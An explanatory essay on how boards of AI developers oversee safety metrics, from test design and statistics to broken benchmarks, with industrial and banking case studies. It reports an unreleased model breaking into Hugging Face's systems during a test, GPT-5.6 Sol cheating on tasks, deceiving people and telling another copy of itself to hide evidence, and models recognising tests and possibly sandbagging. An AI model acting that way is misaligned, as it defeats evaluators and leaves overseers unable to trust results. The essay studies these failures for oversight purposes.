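# Board oversight of safety metrics at AI developers, and what it misses

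## Who decides that a model is safe enough, and who oversees them

Companies that develop large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, measure how dangerous each new model might be. They rely partly on those measurements to decide whether to continue training a model, use it inside the company or release it to the public. A *safety metric* is a measurement used as evidence that a model, or a safeguard around it, is safe enough, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses or its score on a test of hacking skill. Every safety metric rests on *underlying assumptions*, claims that must be true for the number to mean what readers think it means. For example, a high refusal rate is evidence of how the model will behave outside the laboratory only if the test requests resemble those that ill-intentioned people will send.

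Executives decide whether a model is safe enough. An *oversight body* is any board, board committee, trust or council whose job is to check management's safety decisions. Its members rarely run tests themselves, so they depend on what managers send them, which may be a page or two at the end of a long chain of reports. The leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) do not all arrange this chain the same way, but OpenAI has published its procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

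### From the test to the release

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and on who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and accelerating AI research. For each, OpenAI sets two *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A model can reach the upper threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.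 In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 statement, OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

Researchers first run a set of automated tests on every model within the framework's scope. The tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report. It can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the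 safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes different conditions.

None of this binds the executives. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

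OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules, reports that the company has, out of caution, treated models as over a threshold merely because it could not rule this out. This document and the Preparedness Framework also set different bars for the harm in question. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while the later document counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A director who is told that a model is safe enough therefore needs to know which bar was applied.

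OpenAI's procedure does not cover every model. It applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to internal agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend what AI can do, and to changes that make an earlier report inapplicable. Smaller or adjusted copies of a model that stayed below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If the group rules a model out of scope, an oversight body may have no report on that model to read.

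Safety decisions made before release now matter too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal use and external release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was also rewriting the procedure itself, the Preparedness Framework, because it no longer fitted the systems under development.

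### What a board can do

A company's board of directors sets its priorities, appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and oversees the risks the company takes. Management, meaning the chief executive and other senior executives, runs the company day to day. Many directors work part-time and hold other posts, so boards hand detailed work to committees.

Several AI developers have a corporate form that changes which interests directors may consider. A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI is a PBC, and Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the company's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let it become one. The concession the group considers most important is an unusual requirement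 that directors, in decisions on safety and security, consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of the board. Such arrangements can change directors' motives, but they don't by themselves improve the information directors receive, so a director who cares only about the mission will still approve a dangerous model if the report on it looks good.

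How much the information matters depends on the oversight body's powers. If the body must approve a release, managers cannot proceed until they satisfy it. If it only has a right to be informed, the release can go ahead without its response, and managers face no consequence for a late or thin report. A power to delay or reverse a release falls between the two, because the body can stop the release only if it learns in time that it needs to.

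OpenAI's committee, which became an independent board committee under *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024), has this intermediate kind of power. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but management does not need the committee's prior consent. One argument for this arrangement is that OpenAI releases models more often than it used to, and part-time directors who had to sign off on each one might approve them without real scrutiny, or become reluctant to criticise a decision they had shared in. However, the arrangement works only if directors hear about problems. Reversal also has practical limits, since a company can withdraw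 a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that the public has downloaded.

### What counts as a blind spot

A *blind spot* is a fact that matters to a safety decision and that someone in the organisation knows or could find out, but that normal reporting does not bring to the people who make or oversee the decision. An invented case shows how a blind spot differs from other ways a safety decision can go wrong.

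A developer tests a new model with 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. The model refuses 980, more than the 950 the developer requires, and the board's committee receives a slide that reads "98 percent: pass".

In the first version of the story, the engineer who wrote the requests knows that they are all in English. A colleague has tried a few dozen in Portuguese, and the model refused only 70 percent. The two discuss this in a project chat, but the report form has no space for it and neither thinks of telling anyone senior. The committee never learns of the result, so it has a blind spot even though nobody has hidden anything.

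Now suppose that the team did test other languages and every known trick for getting round refusals, and the figure held up. Eight months after the release, a stranger invents a trick that no researcher had thought of. No one could have resolved this uncertainty for the committee beforehand, because nobody yet knew of the trick.

In another version, the head of testing sees the Portuguese result, fears it will delay the launch and deliberately conceals it by ordering the staff to leave it out. The committee knows as little as in the first version, but better report forms would not have helped.

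Finally, suppose the Portuguese result appears on the first page of the report. The executives release the model anyway because a separate filter catches most such requests, and the committee reads their reasoning and lets the decision stand. The decision may prove to be a bad one, but the executives and the committee knew about the result when they accepted the risk.

The borders between these cases are less clear than in the examples. An organisation could find out almost anything given unlimited time, so "could find out" has to mean that it had the means to check before the decision. A fact can also be a blind spot for one group and an accepted risk for another. Executives who weigh the Portuguese result and don't tell the board, for example, have accepted a risk that the board doesn't know about. When a manager avoids running the Portuguese test for fear of the result, the case falls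 somewhere between a blind spot and concealment. Outsiders can seldom tell exactly where, because that depends on the manager's motive.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki's explanation leaves open whether this was a blind spot, which depends on whether anyone at OpenAI had evidence that the model was more capable than the company assumed, or could have obtained such evidence before the test began.

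### Where an assumption can drop out

People can lose sight of an assumption behind a safety metric at five points between the laboratory and the boardroom: when they choose the test, run it, summarize the results, escalate them and make the decision.

The choice of test comes first because people who later read the results cannot recover what the test left out. OpenAI's automated tests measure proxies, and a proxy is useful only while it tracks the ability or harm it represents. In the invented case, the assumption that English requests could represent all requests was made at this stage, before anyone had produced a number.

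A test's result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Even so, the company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A reader who takes the score as an upper bound may therefore underestimate the model.

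OpenAI's Capabilities Report has room for "noteworthy" observations and its Safeguards Report for "notable" limitations, but whoever writes these summaries judges which doubts to include.

Escalation means passing a report or a worry from one level to the next. OpenAI's framework promises the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports, but lists no document that the committee routinely receives. In *AI Safety*, a law-firm memorandum for the boards of companies that make or use AI, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues recommend that directors ask management whether a system has been tested for safety, accuracy and fairness, and make sure that a governance framework exists and works. These are sensible questions, but a manager in the invented case could truthfully say that the system had been tested, and directors would learn of the Portuguese result only if one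 of them asked what the test had assumed.

People deciding whether a model is safe enough may see an assumption and give it no weight, or rely on it and later forget that they did. OpenAI has a safeguard against forgetting. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, the company writes down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. Somebody still has to notice when the conditions change. For its most capable models, OpenAI undertakes to decide every six months whether its published safety report needs an update.

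### What outsiders can see

AI developers, like most companies, do not publish their board minutes or the papers directors read, and most have not published the mandates of the committees that oversee safety. Outsiders rely on safety frameworks, incident reports, testimony, lawsuits and the press.

A framework is evidence of what a company intends. OpenAI's lets the board's committee demand information, but doesn't show whether it has ever done so. The company also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, but says it may redact or summarise them, for example to protect intellectual property. Incident reports can be much more detailed, but the company involved often writes them, and they exist only because something went wrong. Witnesses may testify under oath, but often long after the event and with a stake in the dispute.

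Lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal documents, but they begin with allegations. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these claims. Press reports depend on who is willing to talk. For example, the account of the missing monitoring at OpenAI rests on what the company's own chief scientist chose to explain.

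Outside evaluators with access to a developer's staff and systems might fill some of the gaps, but they work under restrictions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the terms announced by Apollo Research, one of four evaluators at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined. The restriction on conversations matters particularly for blind spots, because employees may know facts that they have shared only with one another and never put in a report.

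The public record also probably over-represents failures of oversight. A committee that quietly talked management out of a release would leave little trace, whereas a break-in at another company produces reports, headlines and a lawsuit. It is hard to say how large this bias is, since a developer whose committee had stopped a dangerous release would also have some reason to advertise it.

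## What a safety score takes for granted

The slide in the invented case, "98 percent: pass", misled the committee because one assumption behind it was false. Most safety metrics rest on several assumptions. Suppose the same developer wants to know whether its model could break into well-defended computer systems. Testers build 30 practice networks, each with a hidden flaw, and have the model attack each one ten times. The model never gets in, and the committee's next slide reads "0 break-ins in 300 attempts: below threshold".

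The threat behind this slide is that criminals will use the model to break into a bank or a hospital. The model scored 0 out of 300 on the practice networks used to test for this threat, and the developer therefore claims that it falls short of the capability threshold for hacking.

### From the threat to the claim

When it chooses the practice networks, the developer assumes that they measure the danger that matters. Real intruders often trick an employee into handing over a password, so a persuasive model could be dangerous and still score zero. Researchers call the fit between a test and the quality it should measure *construct validity*. One way to check it is to see whether different tests of the same ability agree, a method that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes from the social sciences. If the model had done well on another hacking test,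 the developer would have reason to doubt the score of zero.

The developer also assumes that its testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, which a score of zero cannot confirm. Medical researchers face a similar problem with side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, observed that studies report more side effects when they look for them more carefully, and advised reviewers to ask how rigorous the search was. A director could likewise ask how rigorous the 300 attempts were.

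Even a thorough search tells the developer little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, for example by deliberately doing badly.

A safety claim is about the product customers will use, so the score also assumes that testers ran the same *configuration*, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, time limits and filters. If they tested the model without internet access and customers get it with access, the score describes a different system from the one customers use.

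Finally, the developer assumes that the test environment worked as described. If ten of the practice networks had crashed, or their flaws were unreachable, no model could have broken into them, and 100 of the 300 attempts would be worthless. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports that it found and fixed several such faults in the software it used to run a coding test. It also published details of its hardware, because hardware can affect scores. The environment also includes the containment around the model, and that containment failed in the July attack on Hugging Face.

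In a test for a dangerous skill, half-hearted testing, a model that performs below its ability and a crashed network all lower the score, and a low score is the result that lets a release go ahead.

### How much a clean result proves

Even if every assumption holds, the model may have failed 300 times partly by luck. Let *p* be the true chance that it breaks into a network of this kind on any one attempt. The chance that it fails on all of *n* independent attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

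(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 attempts, the upper limit is about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't exclude a rate of 1 percent, which would produce 10,000 break-ins in a million attempts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean attempts.

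The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they probably aren't. If the model can't find the flaw in a particular network, repeated attempts on that network will fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten attempts on each of 30 networks contain no more information than 30 attempts, and the upper limit rises to nearly 10 percent, or 100,000 break-ins in a million attempts. The slide doesn't show whether the model attacked 300 different networks or 30 networks ten times each.

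Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a sliding scale on which a group of related questions counts as anything from a single observation, if its results are perfectly correlated, to one observation per question, if they are unrelated. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might have shifted a score, more than tripled after Miller allowed for the grouping.

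The standard formula for error bars doesn't work on a clean result. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so when either is zero the margin of error is zero too, even though 300 attempts can't establish that the true rate is zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of AI tests, advises against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that companies' test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in use process billions a day. They try to close this gap by getting more information from each test query. A query that usually produces a refusal may still produce harmful instructions once in a thousand tries, so they estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every query in the test and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. When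 they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That is considerably better than counting passes and failures, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for a catastrophic risk. Like the 3/*n* limit, the method requires that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

### When the test itself is faulty

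Some of the best-documented measurement errors concern tests of programming skill. These tests measure what a model can do, and OpenAI uses progress on such tasks as evidence under its Preparedness Framework. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects. For each problem, a model receives the program's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. Automatic tests hidden from the model check the fix. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

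In February 2026 OpenAI told developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some of the automatic tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it didn't ask for. The audit covered only the hard problems, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16 percent of the 500.

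OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered of each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem description, for at least some problems. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, whereas the flawed tests, which reject correct work, make it look less capable and so less dangerous. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which effect is larger.

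OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while software engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the 30 percent estimate and the 80.3 percent pass rate are both right, the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks. A test could have accepted an incomplete fix, or the model could already have had the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models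 copied solutions from the projects' own records.

People outside OpenAI could find these faults too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set, which concluded that between 15 and 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. The maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

The audits show that careful people can miss such faults for a long time, but two popular coding tests may not be typical. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' judgements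 were also imperfect, since pairs who read the same article agreed only moderately.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 percent test only for risks their designers defined in advance, and 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Both reviews cover published benchmarks, and developers' private tests could be better or worse.

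Yu and colleagues suggest making a refusal rate more informative by multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model answers by how often people make such requests. In the invented case with the 98 percent refusal rate, suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon. The model would then give a harmful answer to one request in five million, or about 200 such answers on a service that handles a billion requests a day. Whether 200 is acceptable depends on how useful the answers are to someone trying to build a weapon, which the refusal rate does not measure.

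### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models the records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asking whether each was a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

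A model that can recognise a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models changed their behaviour, but they describe other work that bears on this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Researchers at several institutions have also strengthened or suppressed the patterns inside a model that correspond to recognising a test, and this changed the model's behaviour on safety tests. These patterns seem to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six open models examined, a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

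Developers cannot adjust a safety score to account for models recognising tests, because the direction of the error is unknown. A model may behave well because it treats the test as supervised, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or exploit the test to get a higher score. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how easily models recognise each safety test alongside the results. They acknowledge that the real sessions in their study came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic, so a model in commercial use might distinguish tests from real sessions more or less easily.

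### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026, a single scoring decision changed the headline result for one of OpenAI's models by a factor of more than 20. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, was measuring the model's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model will complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent.

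To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first times human experts on a large collection of software tasks. It then runs the model on each task, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 50 percent. A model with a time horizon of ten hours would fail about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours. The figure does not measure how long the model itself works.

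METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
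|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment depends on an assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure lowers the model's score even on tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with programming work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Its standard method at least predated the results, whereas an evaluator who chose a method afterwards, perhaps under pressure, could pick whichever figure suited the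 launch.

Cheating is only one source of uncertainty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In November METR released an updated collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

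Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself had listed, including that a computer can score every task and that few tasks punish mistakes. If he is right, a long time horizon may exaggerate what a model can do in a real company. For a safety decision, overestimating a model's abilities would be less worrying than underestimating them, although a board that acted on exaggerated figures might delay useful products needlessly.

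### What fits on one line

Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had received METR's evaluation as a single line: "Time horizon 11.3 hours; below Critical for AI self-improvement." Both halves would match what METR published. METR based the second half on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, but a director would naturally assume that it followed from the time horizon.

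The line would also leave out the cheating, which is itself a safety finding. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including some in which it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but said it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A board's chart of incidents per quarter would show that drop as an improvement.

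Still, boards need summaries. A part-time director cannot read the records of 300 hacking attempts, and a committee that received every caveat would have trouble finding the important ones. An imprecise figure can also be good enough for a decision. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could only place the time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, but it still judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement.

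Uncertainty about a score matters only if some value within its range would change the decision. Suppose the developer in the invented hacking test had set its threshold at breaking into half of the practice networks. Even an upper limit of 10 percent would be well below that, so the directors could safely ignore the dispute about independent attempts. But if they thought one success in a thousand was too many, they could conclude almost nothing from the same clean result.

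A short summary can include this information. The developer's slide could read: "No break-ins in 300 attempts on 30 networks; true rate could be nearly 10 percent. Tested without internet access, which customers will have." A director who read it would know to ask for another test before release.

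## Earlier cases: BP, JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and NASA

Oil companies, banks and space agencies based dangerous decisions on summary figures long before AI developers existed. After some of those decisions ended badly, official investigators read internal emails, questioned staff and compared what employees had known with what the people in charge had seen. Boards rarely publish such material voluntarily, so these inquiries show in unusual detail how people pass a reassuring number upwards but leave out the doubts about it.

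### BP's Texas City refinery, 2005

In the years before its Texas City refinery exploded, BP judged safety there mainly by the injury rate. Most injuries come from falls, vehicle accidents and similar mishaps, which usually hurt one person at a time. Engineers call preventing these accidents *personal safety*. *Process safety* means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once.

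BP assumed that a refinery with few injuries also had its dangerous processes under control. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, found that this assumption had given the company false confidence. A refinery can reduce injuries by enforcing seat belts and work rules while its pipes and gauges deteriorate. Other companies made the same mistake, and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Before the explosion, OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

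People at the refinery had better information. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the share of process-safety tasks that the site completed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The refinery's process-safety manager said the decline began when the company dropped the completion rate from its bonus formula. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They found that workers had an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and believed managers worried too much about seat belts. On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the site's own safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

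Some of this reached BP's executives. In July 2004 refinery managers told the company's head of refining about equipment problems, but also about a "best ever" injury rate. In February 2005 they showed two vice-presidents the consultants' main findings. BP's vice-president for safety in refining later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had held back because injury rates had improved. These executives knew of the danger and accepted it because of the wrong metric, so they did not have a blind spot in the strict sense.

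BP's board had less information because managers' safety reports left out three major accidents at the refinery. The Baker panel also found that staff combined the figures for individual refineries before they reached the board. The directors received reports on safety risks and on what managers were doing about them, but none had a background in refining or process safety. The Chemical Safety Board later called on BP to appoint a director with that background.

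On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge gave them a reassuring number too, showing the level falling while it rose. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment.

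The two inquiries agreed that BP had measured the wrong thing but reached different conclusions about its spending. The Chemical Safety Board found that years of cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable, and that BP had sought budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005. The Baker panel, which BP funded and whose terms ruled out assigning blame, could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

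### JPMorgan's trading loss, 2012

Banks measure trading risk with *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the most that a set of investments should lose on all but the worst days. If the VaR is $100 million at 95 percent confidence, the bank should lose more than $100 million on only about one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, and traders who exceed a limit have to reduce their positions or ask permission to keep them.

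In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, bet so heavily on corporate debt that the whole bank exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase, and the unit promised that a better model was coming. When the unit switched models at the end of the month, its VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), although its investments were no safer.

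JPMorgan assumed that the new model measured the risk more accurately than the old one. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate inquiry on the investment website Insider Monkey, quotes the investigators' finding that the model contained flawed and untested parts. The man who had built the model at the portfolio manager's request also ran it, and staff had to upload trading data by hand every day for the calculation.

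The bank's own task force found a simple error in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) ÷ ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the correct answer was 20 ÷ 100, or 20 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 20 ÷ 200, or 10 percent. Markets therefore looked half as volatile as they were. The task force could not say how much of the fall in VaR came from this error.

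Another of the bank's risk models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but one of the unit's risk managers dismissed the result. The unit did not report its problems to senior management or the board. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation to investors, called the unit's judgement, execution and escalation "poor". The task force also concluded that Dimon could have tested what he was told more thoroughly.

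On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, which eventually grew to more than $6.2 billion. The bank's quarterly report that day stated that its controls over disclosure were effective, as the SEC, the US securities regulator, later recounted. Investors learned of the change to the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model on a call the same day, when Dimon said that the bank had gone back to the old model and that the unit's first-quarter VaR was $129 million instead of the $67 million reported in April. *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*, a press story reposted by Better Markets, reports that the bank told the regulator it had not been obliged to disclose an interim change that it had since reversed.

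The inquiries reached different conclusions about how innocent all this was. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) pointed out that the task force's view of Dimon matched his own. Senate investigators were harsher, finding that the bank had manipulated documents and that Dimon had briefly withheld information from regulators, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Faulted on Controls and Disclosure in Trading Loss* (2013). If they were right, the case involved concealment as well as a bad model, and a better risk report would have solved only part of the problem.

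### Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. To measure this risk, the bank estimated its *economic value of equity*, the present value of what it owned minus the present value of what it owed, and set a limit on how far this could fall.

The result depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank. When interest rates rise, a deposit that stays for years at a low rate becomes more valuable to the bank, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds. Consider a hypothetical bank that holds $100 billion in bonds and owes depositors $100 billion. If rates rise by two percentage points, a bond or deposit loses about two percent of its value for each year of its duration, which is roughly the average time until the money comes back.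 If the bonds have a duration of six years and the deposits two, the bonds lose $12 billion and the value of the bank's debt to depositors falls by $4 billion, for a net loss of $8 billion. If the bank instead assumes that deposits have a duration of five years, the calculated net loss falls to $2 billion.

In April 2022, while in breach of its limit, Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. This lowered the risk its model calculated, but the bank held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. The Federal Reserve (2023) considered the new assumption poorly supported. Many deposits had arrived recently, so the bank had little history to go on, and higher interest rates would give customers a reason to move their money.

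Supervisors knew that Silicon Valley Bank had serious weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, three times the average for similar banks, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's review by CCUL, a credit-union association. The Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. It also blamed the directors for failing to hold management to account, although they had not received adequate information. Managers' updates did not properly highlight the bank's difficulty in meeting withdrawals until November 2022.

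On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Under the earlier, more cautious assumption about deposits, the bank would have been over its limit, and managers would have had to reduce the risk or justify it to the board. Even that assumption would not have predicted such a fast run.

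### NASA's Challenger and Columbia

After each space shuttle flight, engineers inspected the vehicle and its recovered boosters for damage. Rubber seals called O-rings kept burning gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. The designers had not intended the gas to reach the seals, but engineers found seal erosion after the second flight, in 1981, and again after later flights.

NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied the damage and concluded that a seal could lose more rubber than any had lost so far and still hold. Each safe return seemed to confirm this. Managers claimed a "safety factor of three" because a seal had eroded only a third of the way through its radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning. He said the seals were not supposed to erode, so any erosion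 showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

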